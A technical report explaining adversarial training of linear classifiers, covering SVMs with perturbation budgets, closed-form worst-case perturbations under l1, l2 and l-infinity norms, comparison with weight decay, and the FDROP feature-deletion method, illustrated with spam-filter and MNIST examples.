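# Adversarial training of linear classifiers: support vector machines with perturbation budgets in the training objective

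## Linear classifiers and an opponent who alters the inputs

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by adding up weighted measurements and taking the sign of the total. Adversarial training assumes that someone will tamper with the inputs, so it fits the classifier to minimize the loss under the most damaging alteration within a set limit, called the perturbation budget. Much of the early work concerned spam, and a spam filter is still the easiest example to follow.

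### Scores, margins and the hinge loss

A spam filter operates on features, numbers computed from an email's text, such as how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs. The features of one email form a vector $x$. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, collected in a vector $w$, and an offset $b$. It computes the score $w \cdot x + b$ and labels the email as spam ($y = +1$) if the score is positive and as legitimate ($y = -1$) if it is negative. Many filters of the 2000s had this form, even where their designers thought in probabilities. For example, naive Bayes, which combines the evidence of each word as if the words were independent, is a special kind of linear classifier, as Lowd and Meek note in *Adversarial Learning* (2005).

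A toy filter has an offset of −1 and three words in its vocabulary: "pills" with weight +2, "free" with +1 and "meeting" with −1.5. An email that contains "pills" and "free" once each scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the filter labels it as spam.

The margin of a point is its score multiplied by its true label, $y(w \cdot x + b)$. It is positive when the classifier is right, and its size is how much the score would have to change to flip the predicted label. The hinge loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - \text{margin})$. It is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises by one for every unit below that, so a correctly classified point with a margin of 0.5 still has a loss of 0.5.

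A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that minimizes the hinge loss over the training data plus a penalty on the size of $w$:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr)$$

Here $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $w$, and the constant $C$ sets how much the losses count against the penalty. Without the penalty, the number 1 in the hinge loss would have little meaning, because doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every margin without changing any decision. On data that a line can separate, a learner could then bring the loss to zero just by scaling up the weights. The penalty prevents this. It also favors a wide gap between the classes, since a point's distance from the decision boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by $\|w\|_2$, and small weights with margins of at least 1 therefore keep points far from the boundary. Nguyen,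 Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, start from the same objective (with $b$ absorbed into $w$) and recall that the method is named after the support vectors, the small subset of training points on which the boundary depends.

### The opponent's move

Spammers learned early to lower their emails' spam scores. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) describe them adding words typical of legitimate mail and breaking up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. With the toy filter, adding "meeting" once lowers the email's score from 2 to 0.5. Adding it twice lowers the score to −1, and the email reaches the inbox with its sales pitch unchanged.

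Security researchers call it evasion when the opponent alters inputs at test time, after training has fixed $w$ and $b$. Corrupting the training data is a separate attack, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) and most of the field call poisoning.

An alteration of this kind is a perturbation, a vector $\delta$ that the opponent adds to $x$. If $\delta$ could be anything, no filter would work. But alterations can also defeat the opponent's own purpose. Deleting the name of the product would greatly improve a spammer's score but ruin the advertisement. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a thief with a stolen credit card, who can choose amounts that resemble the owner's purchases but gives up some of the profit. A perturbation budget represents such tradeoffs as a hard limit. It consists of a set $\mathcal{U}_i$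 of permitted perturbations for each point $x_i$, together with a number for the size of the set.

The set of allowed perturbations reflects an assumption about the opponent. Zhou and colleagues, like Dalvi and colleagues before them, let only the malicious points move, because a spammer cannot edit other people's legitimate mail. Nguyen and colleagues let every training point of either class move anywhere within a ball of its own radius, because they are concerned with measurement noise, which can affect either class. The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, and many researchers switch between the two interpretations without saying so.

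With the budget in place, the training problem becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{U}_i}\ \max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i(w\cdot (x_i+\delta_i)+b)\bigr)$$

This is a min-max problem, and the order of the two operations matters. For each candidate $w$ and $b$, the inner maximization finds the permitted perturbation of each point that maximizes its hinge loss under that classifier. The outer minimization then compares candidates by the sum of these worst-case losses and the penalty. Since the hinge loss never rises as the margin grows, the opponent can maximize the loss by making the margin as small as the budget allows.

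The opponent in this formula moves second and knows the weights exactly. Few spammers know that much, but an opponent who knows less can do no more damage within the same budget, so the worst case covers less informed opponents too. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, call min-max solutions too pessimistic because they ignore the opponent's own motives, and a real spammer need not choose the alteration that hurts the filter most. In their more general game, each side has its own payoff, and the min-max problem is the special case in which one side's gain equals the other's loss.

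### What the budget does inside the objective

The toy filter can show the effect on the weights. Suppose the training set also contains a legitimate newsletter with "free" twice and "meeting" once. It scores 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is correct but gives a hinge loss of 0.5. If training changes the weight of "meeting" from −1.5 to −1.2, the newsletter's score moves to −0.2 and its loss rises to 0.8. In ordinary SVM training, the only benefit of this change is a smaller penalty on $w$, since the spam email has a loss of zero either way.

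If the budget now lets a spammer add "meeting" once to each spam email, the worst-case hinge loss of the spam email is 0.5 at the old weight and 0.2 at the new one. Lowering the weight therefore reduces the loss on the spam email by 0.3, the same amount by which it raises the loss on the newsletter. With two such spam emails in the training set, the lower weight reduces the total loss. Training under a budget thus shifts weight away from features that an opponent can easily change, but it increases the loss on legitimate mail that those features helped to identify.

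Adding altered spam to the training data and training as usual is a more obvious remedy, but the added emails stay fixed and contain the words that worked against an earlier filter. Once retraining has reduced the weight of "meeting", the best word to add may be "agenda", which none of the altered emails in the training set contain. The min-max objective avoids this problem because its inner maximum covers every permitted perturbation for each candidate set of weights.

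The two approaches become the same if the learner makes new worst-case copies for the current weights at every step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats training on perturbed copies this way, as an approximation to the inner maximum. NIST likewise describes adversarial training as an iterative process that generates altered examples and inserts them with their correct labels.

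Another option is to leave $w$ and $b$ alone and add a cleaning or screening step around the classifier. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe the example of image spam. In 2005 spammers began to put their message inside an attached picture, where text classifiers couldn't read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then covered the pictures with random noise. Each countermeasure dealt with a trick already in use. By contrast, a budget in the objective requires a guess in advance about how far opponents will go, and that guess hurts the classifier's performance even when nobody is attacking. Zhou and colleagues concede that their solutions can be overly pessimistic when the real attacks are much weaker than expected.

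### Where the formulation came from

The min-max form predates the spam problem and comes from robust optimization, which looks for solutions that work for every value that uncertain data might take. A group at Berkeley applied it to classifiers around 2002. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) assumes that the learner knows only the mean and covariance of each class. It chooses the linear boundary with the smallest worst-case probability of error over all distributions with those means and covariances, and shows that finding this boundary is a convex problem of about the same complexity as an SVM. El Ghaoui's talk *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (2002) interpreted the ordinary SVM in a similar way for separable data. If every training point is surrounded by a sphere of the same radius, the SVM finds the hyperplane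 that keeps the two classes of spheres apart at the largest possible radius. A year later, El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis worked out the case in which each feature is known only to lie in an interval. The uncertainty in these models came from noise and estimation error, not from an opponent.

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each have costs. They worked out the spammer's lowest-cost way to evade a naive Bayes filter, then the filter's best response. They stopped after one move by each side because computing a full equilibrium is generally intractable. Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. For linear classifiers with continuous features, they showed that an opponent who can only submit trial inputs and see how the classifier labels them can still estimate the weights closely, and that the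 number of trials needed grows only polynomially. Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning from this spam work. They object to later papers that date it from 2014, when small perturbations of images that fooled neural networks became widely known.

The SVM versions followed between 2006 and 2012. Globerson and Roweis's 2006 version minimizes hinge loss when an opponent may delete up to $K$ features from an input. *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines* (2006) treated SVM training under bounded perturbations. Xu and colleagues published their robust SVM in 2009, and Nguyen and colleagues were still making it faster in 2026. In 2012, Zhou and colleagues returned to spam filtering with the adversarial support vector machine (AD-SVM), whose budgets depend on the range of each feature or on the distance to legitimate data. Mądry and colleagues, who made the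 same min-max form the standard way to train robust neural networks, traced it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

### Why the linear case still matters

In a neural network the inner maximum is the hard part, because the loss as a function of $\delta$ has many separate peaks and a training procedure has to search among them. The usual search, projected gradient descent, takes small steps that increase the loss and moves back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. To test how reliable this search is, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar heights. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will not find much worse perturbations, though, as they acknowledge, an isolated higher peak could still exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that when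 an attack fails, either the model is robust or the search missed a perturbation that would have worked.

Running $k$ steps of the search inside every weight update also multiplies the computation per update by $k$, according to *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026). The paper proposes replacing the search with a formula that is exact only for a linearized version of the network.

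For a linear classifier no search is necessary. The score of an altered input is

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)+b = (w\cdot x+b) + w\cdot\delta,$$

so the perturbation contributes a term of its own, in which $x$ does not appear. The opponent has only to push $w \cdot \delta$ as far as possible in the harmful direction. When the budget limits the norm of $\delta$, the furthest it can go is the size of the budget times the dual norm of $w$, a measure of how far one unit of budget can move the score. Put that expression in place of the inner maximum and the opponent disappears from the problem, which leaves an ordinary minimization over $w$ and $b$.

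That minimization is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum short of the best value. It is convex because the hinge loss for any fixed perturbation is a convex function of $w$ and $b$, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The solver can therefore find the best classifier for the stated budget, and the worst-case loss it computes is the true worst case, whereas for a neural network it is only the worst loss that a search found. If a point's margin is still positive after the worst perturbation, that proves no permitted alteration of the point changes its label.

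Linear models are also useful in practice. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) point to genetics and computational biology, where features far outnumber observations and researchers often prefer simple, heavily regularized models. One of their test problems is to predict traits of 504 lines of wheat from whole-genome data. Theorists use the linear case to study adversarial training when the opponent's problem is solved exactly. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) tracks the training of generalized linear models with an explicit solution to that problem at each step. In November, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) based part of its analysis on an SVM that must keep every margin at 1 or more while each feature shifts by up to a fixed amount.

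## The worst perturbation of a linear classifier in closed form

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin of a point by $y\,(w\cdot\delta)$, which the opponent has to make as negative as possible. If the norm of $\delta$ may be at most $\varepsilon$, how far it can go depends on the dual norm of $w$, the largest change in score that a perturbation of norm 1 can cause:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u$$

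Let $\hat u$ be a perturbation that attains this maximum. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, the opponent can add $\varepsilon\hat u$, which raises the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, or $-\varepsilon\hat u$, which has the same norm and lowers the score by the same amount. No permitted perturbation does more in either direction. Lowering the score hurts a point with $y=+1$ and raising it hurts a point with $y=-1$, so the worst perturbation is $\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\hat u$ for both classes. The margin that remains is the robust margin of the point:

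$$y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

The worst-case hinge loss is the hinge loss of the robust margin:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr)$$

Since $\hat u$ depends only on $w$, the opponent adds the same vector to every point of one class and its negative to every point of the other.

The argument works for other losses too. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, apply it to the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a version for any convex loss, including losses that penalize a score for being too high as well as too low. The opponent can move the score by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ in either direction, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of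 its ends. The worst end is the one farther from the target for squared error, and always the one with the smaller margin for a classification loss.

The closed form also gives a second proof that the training problem is convex. The expression $1-y(w\cdot x+b)$ is affine in $w$ and $b$, and the dual norm, like every norm, is convex by the triangle inequality. Adding $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to the expression therefore gives a convex function, and taking the maximum with zero keeps it convex. Summing over the training points and adding the SVM's own penalty on $w$ also preserve convexity. The plus sign in front of $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ matters because subtracting a norm would generally destroy convexity.

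### The worst perturbation for three norms

Most work on linear classifiers uses one of three norms. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the opponent can change each feature independently by up to $\varepsilon$. It moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, $\delta_j=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, and the damage is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. So the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, the features share a total change of $\varepsilon$, and a unit change in feature $j$ moves the score by $|w_j|$. The opponent therefore changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the dual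 norm is $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the worst perturbation points straight at the decision boundary, $\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,w/\|w\|_2$.

Take $w=(3,-4)$, $b=0$, and a point $x=(1,-0.5)$ with label $y=+1$. Its score is $3+2=5$. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the three budgets give:

| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of $w$ | Worst $\delta$ | Score after the attack | Worst-case hinge loss |
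|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 4 | (0, 0.6) | 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 | 0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 5 | (−0.36, 0.48) | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7 | (−0.6, 0.6) | 5 − 4.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only the $\ell_\infty$ attack causes any hinge loss, and it still leaves the point correctly classified. The comparison is not quite fair, because the same $\varepsilon$ allows different amounts of change under different norms. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation in the table has a Euclidean length of 0.85, well above the 0.6 allowed under the $\ell_2$ budget. The gap widens with the number of features. If a classifier has $d$ weights that all have absolute value $m$, the margin falls by $\varepsilon m$ under an $\ell_1$ budget, by $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$ under an $\ell_2$ budget and by $\varepsilon m d$ under an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

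### The sign-gradient attack and the MNIST result

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the $\ell_\infty$ case well known. They worked with logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$ falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes the sign of each entry and multiplies by $\varepsilon$. This only approximates the worst perturbation for a neural network, but it is exact for logistic regression because the gradient is always a negative multiple of $y\,w$. The attack therefore gives $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the worst perturbation derived above.

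The sign method can fail on an SVM. In the example, the point with score 5 has a hinge loss of zero, and small changes to $x$ leave it at zero. The gradient of the loss is therefore also zero, so the method gives no perturbation, although the worst one causes a loss of 0.2. An attack on an SVM should use the signs of the weights directly.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images. When the attack changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model misclassified 99%. By the closed form, almost every image therefore had a margin below $0.25\|w\|_1$. People can still read the altered digits because nearly all the original pixels are either ink or blank.

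The number of features largely explains the result. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and under an $\ell_\infty$ budget each contributes to the damage. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because the pixels' effects on the score mostly cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the score typically changes by about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ instead of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. With 784 weights of equal magnitude, the worst perturbation changes the score about 28 times as much as typical noise. A classifier can therefore look stable in tests with noisy images and still fail against an adversary.

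Goodfellow and colleagues took the result as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, disagreed and repeated the experiment. They started from weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7, and trained with a strong penalty on $\|w\|_2$. Under the same attack, their model misclassified 59% of the images, though its error rate on unaltered images rose to 4%. This shows that the 99% figure was due to one particular set of weights and does not hold for all linear classifiers, although a model with a 59% error rate under attack is still not secure.

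Another comparison by Galloway and colleagues fits the theory of dual norms, in which $\|w\|_1$ determines the damage from an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Starting from random weights and using the same penalty coefficient, they got an attack error of 43% with a penalty on $\|w\|_1$ and 64% with a penalty on $\|w\|_2$. They nevertheless preferred the $\ell_2$ penalty, and warned that the error rate for a single attack at a single $\varepsilon$ is weak evidence of robustness in general.

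Goodfellow and colleagues printed their training objective with a sign error. In the notation used here, their loss for a point is $\log\bigl(1+e^{\,y(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-w\cdot x-b)}\bigr)$. This is correct for $y=+1$, but for $y=-1$ the factor $y$ also flips the sign of the penalty, so the attack would reduce the loss. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* has the correct form, in which $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is added for both classes. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) derive the corresponding formula for $\ell_2$ attacks in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*.

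### A penalty inside the loss

The worst-case hinge loss contains a norm of the weights, which makes it look like weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty on the size of $w$ to the training objective. Writing $m_i$ for the margin of point $i$, the two objectives are

$$\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \max(0,\ 1-m_i)+\lambda\|w\|_*$$

Adversarial training gives the sum on the left, with the norm inside each point's loss. Weight decay, on the right, adds the norm once, outside the sum, with a fixed coefficient $\lambda$.

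When the penalty is inside the loss, it applies only to points whose robust margin is below 1. If there are $k$ such points, the norm appears in the left-hand sum with a total coefficient of $k\varepsilon$, and the other points contribute nothing. In the example, the point's robust margin stays above 1 under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets, so training under those budgets treats it as ordinary training would. Weight decay penalizes the size of $w$ regardless of the points' margins. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore called $L^1$ weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training.

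The two penalties can even push the weights in opposite directions. In the earlier example with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.6, the robust margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2. Halving $w$ halves both the dual norm and the margin, so the robust margin falls to 0.4 and the loss rises to 0.6. Multiplying $w$ by 1.25 raises the robust margin to 1 and removes the loss. As long as a point stays correctly classified under the attack, the penalty inside the loss gives no reason to shrink all the weights together. It favors directions of $w$ that have a large margin relative to the dual norm. An adversarial SVM still needs its ordinary penalty outside the loss to fix the scale of the weights.

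If the budget is large enough to make the robust margin negative, shrinking the weights reduces the loss instead. With $\varepsilon=0.8$, the robust margin is $5-5.6=-0.6$ and the loss is 1.6. Halving the weights reduces the loss to 1.3, and setting them to zero reduces it to 1. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, note that when $\varepsilon$ is large enough for the whole data set, training returns a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the more frequent label.

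Galloway and colleagues describe the difference between adversarial training and weight decay geometrically. Adversarial training translates the data with respect to the loss by subtracting the same amount from every margin. Weight decay rescales the data, because smaller weights multiply every margin by the same factor. The size of the translation doesn't depend on how far a point is from the boundary, and they suspect that this limits adversarial training to fairly small perturbations.

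In neural networks, it is less clear how adversarial training and weight decay compare in practice. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon=0.25$, while an $L^1$ weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients brought no benefit. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) used a different network and an $\ell_2$ penalty, and found that strong weight decay reduced vulnerability somewhat, at least in simple setups. The weight decay also lowered the error on unaltered test images from 1.6% to 1.2%.

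### When a data set can be separated under attack

A classifier withstands the attack on a point if the robust margin is positive, that is, if $y(w\cdot x+b)>\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Dividing by the dual norm gives

$$\frac{y(w\cdot x+b)}{\|w\|_*}>\varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the point's distance from the decision boundary in the attack's norm. This distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that brings the point to the boundary. For the point in the example, it is 1.25 in the $\ell_1$ norm, 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm and about 0.71 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

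For a whole data set, the point nearest to the boundary decides. Let

$$\rho=\max_{w\ne 0,\,b}\ \min_i\ \frac{y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}{\|w\|_*}$$

be the largest margin of the data set in the attack's norm. If some classifier labels every point correctly under every permitted perturbation, then all of its distances exceed $\varepsilon$, and so $\rho>\varepsilon$. Conversely, if $\rho>\varepsilon$, the classifier that attains the maximum has all its distances above $\varepsilon$ and survives every attack. A data set that contains both classes can therefore be separated under attack exactly when $\rho>\varepsilon$, and the classifier with the largest margin in the attack's norm tolerates the largest budget.

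Faghri and colleagues give a third description of this classifier, which they take from a textbook on robust optimization. Rescaling $w$ and $b$ together doesn't change any distance, so one can fix the scale by requiring the smallest margin to equal 1. The smallest distance is then $1/\|w\|_*$, and maximizing it means finding the $w$ with the smallest dual norm that keeps every margin at 1 or more. For $\ell_2$ attacks this is the ordinary SVM for separable data, which matches El Ghaoui's picture of spheres around the training points. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the norm to minimize is $\|w\|_1$ instead.

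Two points are enough to show that the choice of norm matters. With a positive point at $(2,1)$ and a negative one at $(-2,-1)$, the ordinary SVM chooses weights proportional to $(2,1)$ and tolerates $\ell_\infty$ attacks with budgets up to $5/3\approx1.67$. A classifier with weights $(1,0)$, which ignores the second feature, tolerates budgets up to 2. No classifier can do better, because an opponent with $\varepsilon=2$ can move both points to the origin. Under an $\ell_1$ attack, the best weights are $(1,1)$, which tolerate budgets up to 3, compared with 2.5 for the SVM.

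Training with an $\varepsilon$ below the limit usually gives a classifier between the SVM and the most robust one. When a data set is separable under attack, many classifiers have positive robust margins everywhere, and the training method determines which one results. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that gradient descent with small steps finds the $w$ with the smallest Euclidean norm that keeps every robust margin at 1 or more. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that, for logistic regression under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the same direction, though very slowly. For the two points above, this direction is proportional to $(2-\varepsilon,\ 1-\varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon \le 1$. It turns from the SVM's direction at $\varepsilon=0$ to the most robust one at $\varepsilon=1$, and stays there until the data stops being separable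 at $\varepsilon=2$.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ may matter more on larger data sets. In experiments by Faghri and colleagues on synthetic separable data with more features than points, adversarial training found the most robust classifier only when they set $\varepsilon$ to the largest tolerable value, which took many training runs to find. Weight decay with the dual norm needed no such search, because on separable data its solution approaches the most robust direction as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. A penalty outside the loss can therefore lead to the same classifier as the best-chosen penalty inside it, if some linear classifier fits the training data perfectly.

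Separability under attack depends on the number of features as well as on $\varepsilon$. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analyze data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, one for each class, and let the number of points and the number of features grow in proportion. They find a sharp threshold in the ratio of points to features. The data is almost certainly separable under attack if the ratio is below the threshold, and almost certainly not if it is above. A stronger attack lowers the threshold.

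On data that no linear classifier separates, some points have negative margins even without an attack, so no positive budget is tolerable in this strict sense. Faghri and colleagues consider finding the largest $\varepsilon$ that keeps the average worst-case loss under a chosen limit. But this replaces the choice of $\varepsilon$ with the choice of a limit, and the search becomes harder because the hinge loss contains the product of two unknowns, $\varepsilon$ and $\|w\|_*$.

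## Budgets that limit how many features change

A norm budget limits how far an input can move. For text, sensor readings and software, it is often more natural to limit how many features change and to let those features change completely. A dead camera pixel, for example, reads zero no matter how bright it was before. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a linear SVM against an opponent that can set up to $K$ features to zero in each input, choosing different features for every input. They called the method FDROP.

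The opponent can also represent accidental loss of features. Globerson and Roweis mention failing pixels, unreliable sensors and words such as "hurricane", which may indicate spam in the training data and later fall out of use. Training for the worst case avoids having to guess which features will go missing.

### The most damaging deletion

Apart from the offset, the margin of a point is a sum with one term per feature, $c_j = y\,w_j x_j$, the contribution of feature $j$. Deleting a feature removes its contribution. The opponent therefore does the most damage by deleting the $K$ features with the largest contributions, and the worst-case hinge loss is

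$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y(w\cdot x+b)+s\bigr),\qquad s=\text{the sum of the } K \text{ largest } c_j$$

The term $s$ stands where $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ stood for a norm budget. But $s$ depends on $x$ as well as on $w$, so the worst perturbation is no longer the same for every point of a class. A word that doesn't occur in an email contributes nothing, and deleting it does no harm. (The formula makes the opponent delete exactly $K$ features. This is the same as "at most $K$" whenever at least $K$ contributions are zero or positive, as is usual with text.)

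In the toy spam filter from the start of this report, "pills" and "free" contribute 2 and 1 to the margin of the email that contains them, and the offset of −1 brings the total to 2. With $K=1$, the opponent deletes "pills", which lowers the margin to 0 and raises the loss from 0 to 1. Globerson and Roweis treat the offset as the weight of a constant feature that the opponent may not delete.

### From subsets to a quadratic program

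For fixed weights, sorting the contributions solves the opponent's problem. Training is harder because the ranking can change when the weights do. Giving the solver one constraint for every set of features the opponent might delete is impractical, since an email with 57 features has about 43 billion subsets of size 10. Globerson and Roweis use two steps to avoid listing every subset.

They first allow partial deletions. Let $\alpha_j$ be the fraction of feature $j$ that the opponent removes. Then

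$$s=\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_j \alpha_j c_j\qquad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_j\le 1,\quad \sum_j\alpha_j=K$$

Allowing partial deletion does not make the opponent stronger. If two features are both partly deleted, the opponent can shift the deletion towards the one with the larger contribution without reducing the damage, and can repeat this until every $\alpha_j$ is 0 or 1. The relaxed problem therefore has the same maximum as the original, and it is a linear program.

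The second step replaces this linear program with its dual, a minimization problem that has the same optimal value:

$$s=\min_{z,v}\ Kz+\sum_j v_j\qquad\text{subject to}\quad z+v_j\ge c_j,\quad v_j\ge 0$$

The total to be minimized is $Kz + \sum_j v_j$, which counts $z$ once for each of the $K$ deletions and adds an extra amount $v_j$ for each feature $j$. For every feature, $z + v_j$ must be at least the feature's contribution. The total is smallest when $z$ equals the $K$-th largest contribution and each $v_j$ is the amount by which feature $j$'s contribution exceeds $z$, or zero if it doesn't. This minimum is the sum of the $K$ largest contributions. For the spam email, $z=2$ with every $v_j=0$ gives a total of 2, whereas $z=0$ requires $v_j$ values of 2 and 1 and gives a total of 3.

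Duality helps for two reasons. In the maximization, $\alpha_j$ multiplies $c_j$, which contains the unknown weight $w_j$, and products of unknowns can make a problem non-convex. In the dual, each weight appears only by itself. The dual is also a minimization, so it merges with the minimization over $w$ and $b$:

$$\min_{w,b,\xi,z,v}\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2+C\sum_i\xi_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+Kz_i+\sum_j v_{ij},\quad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_iw_jx_{ij},\quad \xi_i,v_{ij}\ge 0$$

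Any permitted choice of $z_i$ and $v_{ij}$ gives an upper bound on the damage to point $i$, and the minimization lowers that bound to the true value wherever the bound affects the loss. The result is a convex quadratic program. Zhou and colleagues use the same duality step in their AD-SVM.

The program has a separate variable for every feature of every point, so with $n$ points and $d$ features it has $O(nd)$ variables, compared with $n+d$ for an ordinary SVM. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand points with a thousand features.

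Globerson and Roweis also considered an opponent who must delete the same $K$ features from every point. This opponent is weaker, but training against it appears to be harder. When the deletions can differ between points, the maximization splits into one easy problem per point. When they can't, the opponent must find a single set of deletions that maximizes the sum of the hinge losses, and Globerson and Roweis knew of no more efficient way to do this than trying every subset.

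### A worked example with one deletion

Suppose the training set has a positive point at $(2,1,1)$ and a negative one at $(-2,-1,-1)$, and $C$ is at least 0.3. By symmetry the offset is zero. The ordinary SVM has weights $w=(\tfrac13,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, which give both points a margin of 1. Two thirds of that margin comes from the first feature. If an opponent deletes that feature, the margin falls to $\tfrac13$ and the loss on each point is $\tfrac23$.

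FDROP with $K=1$ requires a margin of at least 1 after any single deletion, so every pair of contributions must add up to at least 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are $w=(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Each feature now contributes $\tfrac12$, so the full margin is 1.5, and a margin of 1 remains whichever feature the opponent removes. The first feature, which had the largest weight in the ordinary SVM, now has the smallest.

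The dual of the whole training problem shows how the classifier and the opponent balance each other. An ordinary SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training points. In FDROP, the points in that sum have some features partly deleted, and the deleted fractions for each point add up to $K$. In the example, these fractions are $\tfrac79$ for the first feature and $\tfrac19$ for each of the others. Against the final weights, all three deletions do equal damage, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one over another. But if it always deleted the first feature, the trained classifier would rely on the other two.

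### How FDROP performed

Globerson and Roweis began with artificial data with 20 features. They drew the labels from a logistic model in which the first feature had a weight of 5 and each of the others had a weight of −2. In the test data, they deleted the first feature with a probability varied from 0 to 1. The SVM's error rose with this probability, while the error of FDROP with $K=1$ stayed roughly constant. Both errors were between 20% and 30%. In training, FDROP's opponent had deleted the first feature from every positive example that contained it.

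The MNIST experiments used twelve pairs of digits that an SVM confuses more than 5% of the time, such as 4 and 9, with only 50 training images per digit. Up to 150 of the 784 pixels were then deleted at random from each test image. FDROP's error grew more slowly than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted. The best $K$ was well below the number of deleted pixels. For 4 against 7 with 50 deletions, performance improved up to $K=25$. This makes sense, because random deletions mostly hit pixels that matter little, and it takes many of them to do as much damage as a few chosen ones.

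FDROP also had lower error than the SVM on two spam collections, again with 50 training emails. On the public Spambase data, with 57 features per email, it had lower error even when no features were deleted. On one author's mail, with 185 features, it had lower error for up to 20 deletions. With more deletions, both methods did no better than always predicting the more common class.

These tests have two weaknesses. The deletions were random, so the tests don't measure resistance to the worst-case deletions that FDROP was trained against. Globerson and Roweis also chose $K$ on validation data with the same amount of deletion as the test data, but a real user would have to guess that amount.

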